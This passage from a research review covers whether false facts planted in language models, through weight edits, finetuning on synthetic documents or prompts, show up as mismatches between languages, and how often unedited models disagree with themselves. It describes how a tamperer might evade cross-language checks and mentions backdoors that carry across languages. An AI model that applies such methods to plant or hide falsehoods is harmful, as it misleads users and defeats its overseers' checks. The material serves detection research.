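They edited 50 facts at a time, so each question can be affected by one intended edit and 49 stray ones. If all 50 effects were equally strong, the ratio of stray to intended effects would be √49, or 7. So in Hindi, a question about the Eiffel Tower is affected no more by its own edit than by a typical edit to another fact. This might contribute to answers that are neither the original nor the edited one, although all the effects are weak.

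### Whether it pushes in the right direction

Even an edit that reached Hindi at full strength might not produce the right answer there. To measure this, Verma and colleagues ran ROME's search separately in each language. In Hindi it gives a value, v₂, that makes the edited answer likely, and a residual, r₂ = v₂ − Wk₂, which is the change that a Hindi edit would make. The value gap is the difference between that change and what the English edit delivers:

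$$
g = v_2 - (W + \Delta W)k_2 = r_2 - \alpha\, r_1
$$

They then split r₂ into two parts. One part, γr₁, is parallel to the English residual, where γ is a number giving its size and sign. The other, r⊥, is at right angles to it. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

$$
\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}
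$$

As an invented example, suppose the change needed in the test language is 0.5 times the English change plus an orthogonal part of length 0.8, measured relative to the English residual. The squared gap is 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65 if the propagation is 0.4, and 0.45² + 0.8², or about 0.84, if it is 0.05. Even a perfect propagation of 0.5 would leave a squared gap of 0.64, because scaling the English change cannot produce the orthogonal part.

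The real orthogonal parts are larger than this, averaging 0.91 for German, 0.90 for Hindi, 0.88 for Urdu and 0.97 for Chinese at layer 20. Verma and colleagues call this the dominant bottleneck, and it accounts for most of the measured gap.

However, the formula can't explain why the English edit works better in some languages than in others. With the reported averages, it gives a squared gap of about 0.98 for Chinese, 0.90 for German, 0.85 for Hindi and 0.81 for Urdu. By that measure, the edit is further off in German, where it works best, than in Hindi or Urdu.

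It is more useful to compare the gap with the English edit to the gap without it, when α is 0. By the same rough calculation, the edit closes about 15% of the squared gap in German, 4% in Chinese and around 1% in Hindi and Urdu. These differences come mainly from propagation.

A control experiment also suggests that a large orthogonal part need not stop an edit from working. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues compared the residual for an English prompt with the residuals for other ways of putting the same fact:

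- an English paraphrase had an orthogonal part of 0.72;
- a reversed English sentence had 0.83;
- a German translation had 0.83;
- Urdu, Hindi and Chinese translations had 0.92, 0.94 and 1.03.

ROME edits usually carry over to paraphrases, so an edit can evidently work without matching most of the change ROME would make for the new wording. There may be many changes to a layer's output that would make the model answer "Rome", and ROME's search finds only one per prompt. The distant languages differ more than the paraphrase does, by 0.25 on average, so language has an effect beyond wording.

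Verma and colleagues also checked whether they had edited the wrong layer. For each of 82 facts and each language, they chose whichever of seven layers gave the smallest orthogonal part. This is a generous test, because someone editing only in English couldn't know which layer to choose. The orthogonal part was still between 0.77 and 0.80, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 when they always used layer 20.

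The most direct test of the theory is whether edits transfer worse when the gap is larger. Verma and colleagues measured how much more an edit in the test language raised the edited answer's log-probability than an English edit did. This difference had a statistically reliable but weak rank correlation with the size of the gap, between 0.11 and 0.22, so the gap for a particular fact is a poor guide to whether its edit will transfer.

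### Correcting an edit without using the other language

Someone editing in English might try to adjust the edit so that it also works in Hindi, without running a search in Hindi. In terms of the formula, they would replace r₁ with some function of it, f(r₁), chosen to bring the result closer to r₂. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how well this can work on average:

$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_2 - \alpha f(r_1) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \eta \, \mathrm{Var}(r_2)
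$$

Var(r₂) is how much the Hindi residuals vary from fact to fact, and η is the share of that variation that r₁ and α together can't predict. If η is 0, a perfect correction isn't ruled out. If η is 1, the English residual doesn't help predict the Hindi correction for a particular fact.

To estimate how much the English residual reveals about r₂, they tried to predict r₂ from it with a linear model, a small neural network and a method that averages the most similar known cases. At layer 20, the best of these predictors explained 3.6% of the variation in German, 2.8% in Chinese, 1.2% in Hindi and 0.8% in Urdu. The inequality is proven, but these figures are only estimates, and a better predictor might exist. The predictors also didn't use α.

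Some of the unpredictability may have little to do with language. ROME runs a new search for each prompt, and even two English wordings of the same fact produce quite different residuals. Testing how well the residual from one English wording predicts the residual from another would show how much of the difficulty is due to Hindi.

The limit applies only to corrections based on the English residual alone, which is the more important restriction for tampering. It doesn't cover methods that also use the keys, the prompts or the identity of the language. A tamperer can also translate the fact and edit it again in Hindi, much as Hu and colleagues did for Chinese in their mixed edits. The limit makes a Hindi mismatch likely only if the tamperer edits in English with a method the limit covers and makes no attempt to change the fact in Hindi.

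### Bringing the languages closer together first

Verma and colleagues then tried to make later edits transfer better by finetuning layers 16 to 25 of the model on up to 2,000 facts with matching versions in each language. The training brought the model's internal states for the same subject in two languages closer together and pushed those for different subjects apart. It also included next-word prediction on Wikipedia text to limit damage to the model.

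They then made English ROME edits at layer 20 of the retrained Llama. Each cell in the table below gives the figure before and after the retraining. The squared gap is calculated from the reported averages.

| Test language | Propagation (α) | Orthogonal part | Squared gap | Edited answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 73% → 61% |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 1.03 | 50% → 50% |
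| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.97 | 47% → 59% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 34% → 40% |

Propagation rose sharply in every language, but the results were mixed. Verma and colleagues conclude that bringing the keys together is necessary but not enough, because the orthogonal part remains.

Their formula suggests a further reason, since the gap is smallest when α equals γ, the share of the English change that the test language needs. After the retraining, γ was only about 0.26 in Hindi, so a propagation of 0.62 delivers more than twice as much of the English change as a Hindi edit would include. By this calculation, the squared gap grew in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Yet scores improved in Urdu and Chinese, which is another reason to doubt that the gap determines whether an edit works.

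The fall in German is also hard to interpret. The share of facts with the edited answer ahead fell by 11 points, but the average shift towards the edited answer more than tripled, from 0.38 to 1.18. Retraining may have changed which answers the model preferred before the edits.

Results were just as mixed for other combinations of method and model. In Gemma, the retraining lowered ROME's scores in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer, but raised AlphaEdit's scores for layers 24 to 28 in all five languages.

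The retraining also made Llama worse at other tasks. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by between 4 and 8 percentage points in every language. In Urdu it fell from 45% to 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Longer training did more harm. Gemma's perplexity on Urdu text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) had risen from about 15 to nearly 300 by the fifth pass through the data. A tamperer who used this method to hide an edit would risk making the model noticeably worse.

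### What a checker can take from this

If the explanation is right, a checker should look for mismatches in languages whose keys are far from those of the edit language. For an English edit, it should find more in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese than in German. But the model must also be able to give the original answer in the test language, which is more likely if that language was well represented in its training. The best choice may be a language with a different script that the model handles well, such as Chinese for a model trained on a lot of Chinese text.

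A checker usually won't know which language the edit was made in, and could miss it by comparing the wrong languages. When Verma and colleagues used ROME to edit Llama in German, the average shift in English was 0.88, so comparing those two languages might show no conflict. When they edited in Hindi, the shift in English was below 0.01, so asking only in English could miss the edit. Asking in several very different languages would guard against both problems.

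The explanation may also mean that a cross-language test can work even if the model doesn't store each fact separately for each language. These methods don't necessarily change the layers where the model stores the fact, and Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared multilingual representations. A model might therefore use largely shared knowledge to answer in two languages and still fail to carry an edit from one to the other, because only one of the languages produces the key that triggers the edit.

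The biggest exception in their results is AlphaEdit on Gemma. English edits to CounterFact facts shifted preferences by 13.8 in English, 12.6 in German, 8.6 in Hindi, 9.9 in Urdu and 6.1 in Chinese. These shifts are so large that a checker comparing English with Hindi would probably find the edited answer in both. Urdu edits produced a shift of 12.8 in English but only 1.9 in Urdu, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an edit has less effect in languages other than its own. The same method produced almost no shift in English on zsRE, another set of facts, so the CounterFact result may be a quirk of the settings, though it came from one of only two models in the study.

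Both models are small, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the facts have short answers. In a separate check on answers of 1 to 16 tokens, the orthogonal part didn't shrink as answers got longer, but nobody knows whether this holds when a model writes whole paragraphs. Some of the theory, including a bound on the propagation and the predicted link between the gap and the model's output, relies on linear approximations, but the formulas for α and for splitting the ROME gap are exact.

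The explanation is also specific to ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, because it depends on the edit being a fixed change that responds to a particular key. Finetuning on text can change many layers at once and doesn't have to work through a single key for the subject's name. A false fact introduced by finetuning might spread across languages much more easily, but these formulas can't predict whether it would.

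## False facts taught through training documents or prompts

A tamperer can also train a model on documents that treat a falsehood as true, or put the falsehood in the prompt. Whether training documents make the model's answers differ between languages depends on how well facts transfer from one language to another, and the evidence on this is mixed. Models trained from scratch share very few facts between languages with different scripts. But when researchers finetuned an already trained multilingual model on false news, much of it spread to other languages.

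### Fake news in nine languages

Lu and Koehn (2024) ran the closest experiment to this kind of tampering in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*. They added a false claim to each of 100 real news summaries. For example, to a story about an exhibition of AI art in New York, they added the claim that some of the works contained subliminal messages. They then used GPT-4o to expand each real summary into 100 articles and each false version into 20.

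The real articles were all in English. The fake ones came in nine versions: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama3-8B, each on the real articles and one version of the fakes. They then trained every copy on English questions and answers about the real news. Finally, they asked every copy 100 questions in each language about the false claims, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers contained those claims.

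- In the language of the fake articles, at least 60 of the 100 answers contained the false claim.
- When both languages were widely used ones, such as German and Chinese, the count was often above 40.
- When either was a less-used language, such as Urdu or Armenian, it was typically above 20.
- False claims in Hausa appeared 82 times in Hausa but at most 11 times in any other language.

A copy trained only on the real news almost never produced the false claims, so the questions alone didn't prompt them. The Hausa result is less certain, because it contradicts Lu and Koehn's statement, also in the paper, that fakes from every language appeared at least 20 times in English.

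False claims in English spread the furthest, which makes tampering harder to detect by comparing languages if tamperers mostly work in English. But these claims were new and didn't replace anything the model had already learned, so where a claim failed to spread, the model had no original answer to give. A checker would find the claim in one language and nothing in another, which also happens with true facts that a model has learned in only one language. The model also learned the real version of each story in English, which may have helped the false version spread.

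The language of the reply may be a better clue. When asked about the false claims in German, French, Chinese or Russian, the models included text in the language of the fake articles 30% of the time, compared with 3% for questions about the real news. However, the real news was only in English, so a true story learned only from Urdu articles might also lead the models to include Urdu in their replies.

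A checker who already suspects a claim and can see output probabilities could also compare perplexities. On the fake articles in Armenian, the copy trained on Armenian fakes had a perplexity of 1.09, compared with 3.43 for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model. In English, the two perplexities were closer, at 3.3 and 3.9.

Lu and Koehn then tried to remove the false claims by training the models not to produce them. When the claims had been planted in a language other than English, training in English cut false answers by 90% in English but by only 55% in the original language. Training in the original language cut false answers by 97% there but raised them by 11% in English. Only training in both languages removed nearly all of them everywhere. A developer who cleans up a model in English alone could therefore create a mismatch between languages, and a checker might mistake an honest correction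 for tampering.

### How far facts carry over from training text

To measure transfer more exactly, researchers can control everything a model reads. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on pairs of languages and added documents about these facts to the training text. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted this equation to the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions in language A:

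$$
\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B + \varepsilon
$$

N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents about a fact in each language, and ε is the error. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of a document in language B relative to one in language A. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9% for English and Arabic, which still means that about 17 documents in one language have the same effect as one in the other.

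Much of the problem comes from languages using different tokens. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. Almost nothing carried over between them, and a larger model did no better. The transfer ratio was 9% when matching tokens shared 20% of their embeddings (the numbers that represent each token inside the model) and 83% when they shared 50%.

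Writing Arabic in Latin letters left the ratio at about zero, but replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent raised it from 0.9% to 12.6%. So a shared alphabet isn't enough, and the shared tokens have to mean the same thing in both languages, as names often do in English and German. This may also be why weight edits spread mostly within a script.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested real facts. They trained a small English model further on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 facts. The model then chose between five similar answers to each question. In Persian, it was right on 40% of the facts it knew in English and 24% of those it didn't. Before the Persian training, the figures were 28% and 24%, so a little knowledge had carried over. When trained on the full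 Persian text, the model was right on 60% of the facts it knew in English.

Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in English. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly carried over, while the model got about half right for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million. It isn't clear which group a planted falsehood would resemble. For example, the Eiffel Tower is a common subject, but few documents other than the tamperer's would put it in Rome.

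Both experiments may understate what a tamperer could achieve. One used facts about invented subjects, and the other used a model that had never been trained on the subjects' names in Persian. A finished multilingual model has probably learned that the English and Hindi names for the Eiffel Tower refer to the same thing. Learning the names may not be enough, though. When Oji and colleagues kept the names in the Persian text but put them in neutral sentences, accuracy fell further, perhaps because the sentences were repetitive.

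In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on facts about births and deaths in two artificial languages that shared the names of people and cities. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100% across models. It was high when a model came to represent the same fact similarly in both languages early in training. Models were more likely to form separate representations when the languages were easy to tell apart and when each tended to mention different cities or years. One model carried over every year but not every city, a pattern similar to that for weight edits.

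*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a full-sized model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, as it trained. How well the model recalled a fact depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in the training data. Some facts that were rare in other languages carried over from English, especially those involving names.

These results are hard to reconcile with the wide spread that Lu and Koehn found. One likely reason for the difference is that they started with a finished model that was already multilingual. Their questions also described much of the story, and any answer that contained the false claim counted. Their set-up is closer to what a tamperer would do, but it covers only one model.

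### Falsehoods backed by thousands of documents

A tamperer could use far more than 20 articles per claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document finetuning. A language model works from a detailed description of a world where the false fact is true to plan, write and revise varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. For each fact, the researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't keep bringing up the false fact.

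They tested 24 false facts, ranging from plausible ones about recent events to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared the method with AlphaEdit and with the most convincing of 20 prompts. They used three ways to measure how deeply the model had absorbed each fact.

- They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, for example, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
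- They challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and having another model argue against it.
- They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal states, to separate true statements from false ones, and checked how these classified the planted fact.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three measures. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on synthetic documents did well on all three measures, except with the most absurd facts. A stricter probe, trained to find planted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

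A checker who looks for contradictions in English has a fair chance of catching an AlphaEdit edit but a much worse chance of catching a plausible falsehood taught this way. Checking in a second language would be most useful for such falsehoods, but Slocum and colleagues did not do this in their main tests. Their results don't show whether the false fact also appears in another language, such as Hindi, or the original answer survives there.

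A large enough set of documents could overcome weak transfer. At the 5.9% rate that Gaber and colleagues measured, 40,000 English documents would have about the same effect as 2,400 Arabic ones, which is more than they used for any fact. This is only a rough guide, because the rate may not hold at that scale or in a finished model.

### Falsehoods in the prompt

The IKE results showed that a false statement in the prompt is unlikely to cause a mismatch between languages, but it may be detectable in other ways because model outputs often include the statement's source.

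Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train this habit out of models so that researchers could use false facts in safety tests. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a marked part of the prompt stating the fact before each document. They then gave the model false facts that weren't in its training. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the false fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

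The trained model asserted the false facts less often when challenged. After a user twice told it that it was wrong, it still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded answers for not mentioning the prompt raised this to 55%, still below the rate for models finetuned on documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the extra training may only have taught the model to stop naming its source.

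The researchers didn't ask the model questions in another language. They looked for both Chinese and English words for "false" and "wrong" in its internal states, but this doesn't show how it would answer in Chinese.

This method puts the false fact in the prompt, not in the weights. The researchers chose training settings that didn't lead the model to assert the false facts when they were missing from the prompt. A checker who downloaded the model and tested it without the tamperer's prompt would probably get the original answer in every language. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present, pose a similar problem. Researchers reported in 2025 that backdoors can also carry over from one language to others.

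### What the route means for a checker

| How the falsehood enters | Is a mismatch likely? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| English edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit | Yes, mainly in languages with other scripts, if the model knew the fact there | Several direct experiments |
| Documents in a widely used language, added to a finished model | Less likely, because much of the falsehood spreads | Lu and Koehn, with one model and new claims |
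| Documents in a less-used language, added to a finished model | More likely, but other languages may have no answer | Lu and Koehn, mainly the Hausa result |
| Documents in one language during the original training | Likely between different scripts | Gaber and colleagues; Oji and colleagues |
| Tens of thousands of synthetic documents about one fact | Unknown | Slocum and colleagues' main tests used only English |
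| False statement in an ordinary prompt | Unlikely | In-context edits between English and Chinese |
| False statement in the prompt of a model trained to accept it | Unknown | Sutradhar and Roger used only one language |

Matching answers across languages are only weak evidence that nobody has planted a false fact, because a checker usually won't know which method a tamperer would have used. Matching answers may rule out a simple edit made in English, but not a falsehood that the model learned from training documents and repeats in other languages.

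The most useful missing experiment would use English documents to replace facts that a model already knows in both English and Hindi, then measure how often the model still gives the original answers when asked in Hindi. This would take fairly little work. Anyone who still has models finetuned on synthetic documents would mainly need to translate the questions and check that the unedited model knew the answers in Hindi.

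## How often unedited models disagree with themselves across languages

Unedited language models often give conflicting answers in two languages, so a checker who treats every mismatch as tampering will raise false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the model, the languages and the type of fact. For example, of the facts Llama 2 7B answered correctly in English, a second language or both, it got 11% to 38% right in only one. Studies of newer models show that the problem persists, but they mostly report scores that are hard to convert into a false alarm rate.

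### Measuring agreement

The most useful figure for a checker would be the share of questions to which a model gives answers with the same meaning in both languages. Researchers more often count correct answers. If K_a and K_b are the sets of facts that a model answers correctly in languages a and b, their overlap is

$$
\text{overlap}(a,b) = \frac{|K_a \cap K_b|}{|K_a \cup K_b|}
$$

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures consistency in one direction. It takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and calculates the share that the model also judges correctly in another language. Ifergan and colleagues' measure works the same way.

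Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 60 in Chinese, including 55 that it gets right in both. The overlap is 55 of the 85 questions it gets right in at least one language, or 65%, and the one-way score from English is 55 out of 80, or 69%. The model is right in only one language on 30 questions, so its answers to those certainly differ. It is wrong in both languages on another 15, where the two wrong answers may or may not match. The mismatch rate is therefore between 30% and 45%.

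Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a score that includes wrong answers. They called it RankC, for ranking-based consistency. For each question, the model ranks the same list of N candidate answers in both languages. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for one question is

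$$
\text{consist} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}
$$

and RankC is the average over all questions. The weights fall steeply, so the candidates at the top of the list matter most.

Qi and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the original language of *The Godfather*, with three candidate answers. Asked in English, the model ranks them Italian, English, Russian. Asked in Spanish, it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The top answers match, so P@1 is 1. Only one of the top two matches, so P@2 is ½. P@3 is always 1 with three candidates. The score weights these values by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The score is high even though the model's first choice is wrong in both languages.

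RankC compares rankings of candidate answers, so its average is not the percentage of answers that match. With about ten candidates, a question scores at least 0.79 if the top answers match and at most 0.37 if they don't, while two unrelated rankings would score about 0.16 on average. These limits follow from the formula and can be used to estimate how often the top answers matched. If the average is 25%, the top answers matched on at most about 32% of the questions.

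### Early results, and a small editing experiment

Qi and colleagues tested models on about 6,800 questions in 17 languages. Across all language pairs, RankC averaged 32% for XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large and 25% for BLOOM-3b. So in a typical pair of languages, BLOOM-3b ranked different answers first on at least two-thirds of the questions.

These models are old and didn't know many of the facts. BLOOM-3b was right 55% of the time in English and 26% on average across languages. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably between guesses. Size made little difference within the BLOOM family. Going from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters raised average accuracy from 21% to 28% and RankC from 23% to 26%.

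The best predictor of agreement was how many word pieces two languages shared. In a larger set of 53 languages, the correlation between shared word pieces and RankC was between 0.61 and 0.74, depending on the model and on the text used to count them. RankC correlated less with how closely the languages were related (0.28 to 0.40). Gaber and colleagues found that shared word pieces also help facts spread from training text. Edits, too, spread mostly within a script, so ordinary agreement and the transfer of edits may have a common cause.

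Qi and colleagues tested this link directly with six questions. They used ROME to edit BLOOM-3b in English, for example to make it say that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. They then asked about the edited facts in Spanish and Vietnamese, which had a high RankC with English, and in Hungarian and Greek, which had a low one. They chose facts for which the model strongly preferred the correct answer in every language before the edit, and names that used the same tokens in all five languages.

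The table averages their six results. The edited answer's share is its probability divided by the combined probability of the original and edited answers. The third column applies the limit calculated above to the unedited model.

| Test language | RankC with English | Questions with the same top answer as in English | Edited answer's share, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 4% → 65% |
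| Spanish | 52% | at most 66% | 4% → 76% |
| Vietnamese | 49% | at most 62% | 3% → 74% |
| Hungarian | 26% | at most 33% | 6% → 31% |
| Greek | 24% | at most 30% | 4% → 18% |

On all six questions, the edited answer overtook the original in Spanish and Vietnamese but not in Hungarian or Greek. The languages that best expose edits are also those in which the unedited model most often disagrees with itself. A check in Spanish would miss most of these edits because the new answer carries over. A check in Greek would expose them, but the unedited model already ranks a different answer first in Greek for at least 70% of ordinary questions, so a mismatch there is weak evidence of tampering.

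The experiment is too small to establish a general rule, since its six questions cover only four subjects. Hungarian and Greek also aren't among BLOOM's official languages, so the contrast may be between languages the model learned and languages that barely appeared in its training data. Some of the underlying probabilities are very low, which the shares don't show. After the Steve Jobs edit, "Microsoft" had a probability of only 0.6% in English, so the model might have written something else.

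The inconsistency caused by edits may not always rise with the disagreement already present in unedited models. Ifergan and colleagues found pairs of languages that agreed fairly often even though few edits passed between them.

### Rates for Llama 2 and where its languages diverge

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with a cleaner set of questions in *Lost in Multilinguality*. Their dataset, KLAR, has 2,619 facts in 17 languages and leaves out relations with several correct answers, such as which country borders another. They also scored the model's whole answer, because a model that starts with the right token can still finish with the wrong name. In Chinese, for example, "South America" and "Antarctica" begin with the same character.

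For Llama 2 7B, the overlap of correct answers with English was 89% in Spanish, 88% in Dutch, 83% in Hungarian, 78% in Russian, 73% in Japanese, 66% in Korean and 62% in Chinese. So of the facts the model answered correctly in English or Chinese, it got 38% right in only one of the two languages. For the much smaller BLOOM-560M, the overlap with English was 69% in Spanish, 54% in Chinese and 47% in Arabic.

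The Llama 2 figures show the same problem as the BLOOM experiment. Llama 2 contradicted its English answers most often in Chinese, and other researchers found that English edits to similar models rarely carried over to Chinese.

To find where the answers diverge, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, they describe three stages:

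- Up to about layer 12, the model works out which relation the question is about, such as "capital of".
- From about layer 12 to layer 28, it finds the answer, in a form that is largely independent of the language of the question but leans towards English.
- In the last few layers, it turns that answer into the language of the reply.

Many errors appeared in the last stage of processing. When someone asks Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" is the top candidate in the middle layers, but the model outputs the Chinese word for Toronto. Asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, it replaces Amsterdam with The Hague.

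Wang and colleagues then trained a simple linear function to replace the final layers. It raised average accuracy from 71% to 76% in Llama 2 and from 43% to 52% in BLOOM, cutting errors by about a sixth in each model. The remaining errors may involve facts missing from the model, or the linear function may be too crude to fix them.

If this account is right, a checker with access to the weights might be able to tell some natural mismatches from those caused by edits. In the Ottawa example, the middle layers have the same answer in both languages and only the output differs. After an English edit that fails to reach Chinese, the middle layers should already lead towards Rome for the English question and Paris for the Chinese one. Researchers would have to test this on edited models, and the method can't help a checker who sees only the model's replies.

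### Newer and larger models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later models have broader factual knowledge and handle more languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) tested four of them: Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick. Manev asked each question ten times at each of two levels of randomness, in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. GPT-5.1 then translated the answers into a standard English form.

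Manev compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if the model gives each answer equally often in both languages and 1 if the two languages have no answers in common. Averaged over the four models, the distance ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. It also varied widely with the type of fact:

- 0.13 for capital cities;
- 0.36 for a person's religion;
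- 0.40 for city of origin;
- 0.41 for occupation.

These distances aren't mismatch rates. If a model says "France" ten times out of ten in one language and nine in another, the distance is about 0.23, although a checker who compared the most common answers would see no conflict. Some of the distance will also be due to chance, since ten answers is a small sample. Manev deliberately included disputed and ambiguous facts, so ordinary facts would probably show less disagreement. The comparison between types of fact is more useful. A checker would do better to ask about capitals than occupations, provided the tamperer has changed a fact about a capital.

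Increasing a model's size doesn't seem to be enough to make it equally accurate across languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that larger models answered trivia questions more accurately, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

The way a checker asks the question also matters. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from the database Wikidata and made four false versions of each by swapping the subject or the object. They asked five models to judge every statement true or false in eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 85% in German, so it appeared equally accurate in both. But it rejected only about 30% of the plausible false statements in Korean, compared with 56% to 58% in German.

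The difference means that Llama gave opposite verdicts in German and Korean on at least a quarter of these false statements. A checker who asked whether the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could easily get "true" in Korean and "false" in German from an unedited model. Asking "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" instead avoids this particular bias.

Mistral Nemo had a similar weakness in Korean and Japanese, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. Gemini had written the test sentences, which may have raised its overall accuracy, though this doesn't obviously explain why it did equally well across languages. The Qwen3 models tended instead to reject true statements. Qwen3-14B accepted only 22% of the true statements in Korean, so its high scores on false statements were due in large part to how often it answered "false".

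There is little evidence on whether reasoning before answering makes models more consistent. Qwen3 has a mode in which it writes out its reasoning first, and Park and colleagues found much the same pattern across languages with the mode on or off. The comparison covers two fairly small models with a strong bias towards one answer, so it is weak evidence about larger reasoning models. The leading models of 2026 are also far stronger than any in these studies and may contradict themselves less often.

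Developers can train a model to be more consistent. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared several ways of doing this, using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that raised consistency most didn't carry over to questions the model answered in its own words, the kind a checker would ask in a chat window. A reinforcement learning method carried over best, and it also seemed to make the model's internal processing less specific to each language. That should mean fewer false alarms, but it might also help an edit made in one language spread to the others.

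### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Some mismatches come from the checker's questions or from how the checker compares the answers. More careful work can remove many of these.

- A translation may change the question or the expected answer. Manev found translation errors and wrong answers in KLAR, which *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) also uses to test 12 models in 17 languages.
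- The two answers may be different names for the same thing, or one may be more specific. "England" and "Kingdom of England" can both be correct, as can "Christianity" and "Catholicism". A program that compares exact words would report a conflict.
- The model may slip into another language. Manev's scoring guide has categories for replies in the wrong language, words that mix two alphabets and words that don't exist. If a model answers a Bulgarian question about Halle Berry's occupation with the English word "actress", it has given the right fact in the wrong language.

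Wang and colleagues used machine translation to put every question into English and the model's answer back into the original language. This lowered Llama 2's average accuracy from 71% to 54%. Some of the loss may come from translated names that didn't match the expected spelling, but a checker who relies on machine translation would have the same problem.

Other mismatches are real differences in the model's answers. The simplest cause is missing knowledge. When asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b chose London in Russian but Moscow in Ukrainian. The two languages are closely related and the model's answers in them usually matched, but Qi and colleagues point out that these two versions of the question shared few word pieces. A checker who knew nothing about Cameron couldn't tell this mismatch from one caused by an edit, because the answer is right in one language and plausible but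 false in the other.

A question may also have more than one right answer. The chess champion Boris Spassky was a citizen of the Soviet Union and later of France, so a model could correctly name different countries in different languages. Manev's experiments suggest that the model often stores both answers and that the language of the question determines which one it gives. When he prompted Gemma in English to answer as a typical German would, its English answers moved closer to its German ones.

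This might give the checker a follow-up test. If the mismatch comes from cultural emphasis, telling the model in English to take a German point of view could lead it to the answer it gives in German. A ROME edit made in English would probably still produce the edited answer, since the subject's English name triggers the edit. Manev tested only unedited models, so it is a guess that edited ones would behave differently.

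Finally, the right answer may depend on where the person asking lives. In Germany, people return empty plastic bottles to a shop to get their deposit back, while in many other places they put them out for recycling. A model asked what to do with the bottles could reasonably give different answers in German and English.

The same difficulty arises in medicine, where tampering could be especially dangerous. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes researchers' disagreement over whether a medical question should get the same answer in every language or one that suits the local context. Many benchmarks assume the answer should be the same. One used Spanish physicians' answers as the standard for every language without consulting doctors in other countries. A model that appropriately adapted its advice to the reader would look inconsistent by that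 standard, and a checker might mistake the adaptation for tampering.

### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

Researchers have also used cross-language mismatches to look for ordinary mistakes. In *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a system called Rowen that treats conflicting answers in English and Chinese as a sign of model uncertainty. If the answers conflict too often, Rowen searches the web and prompts the model to correct its answer.

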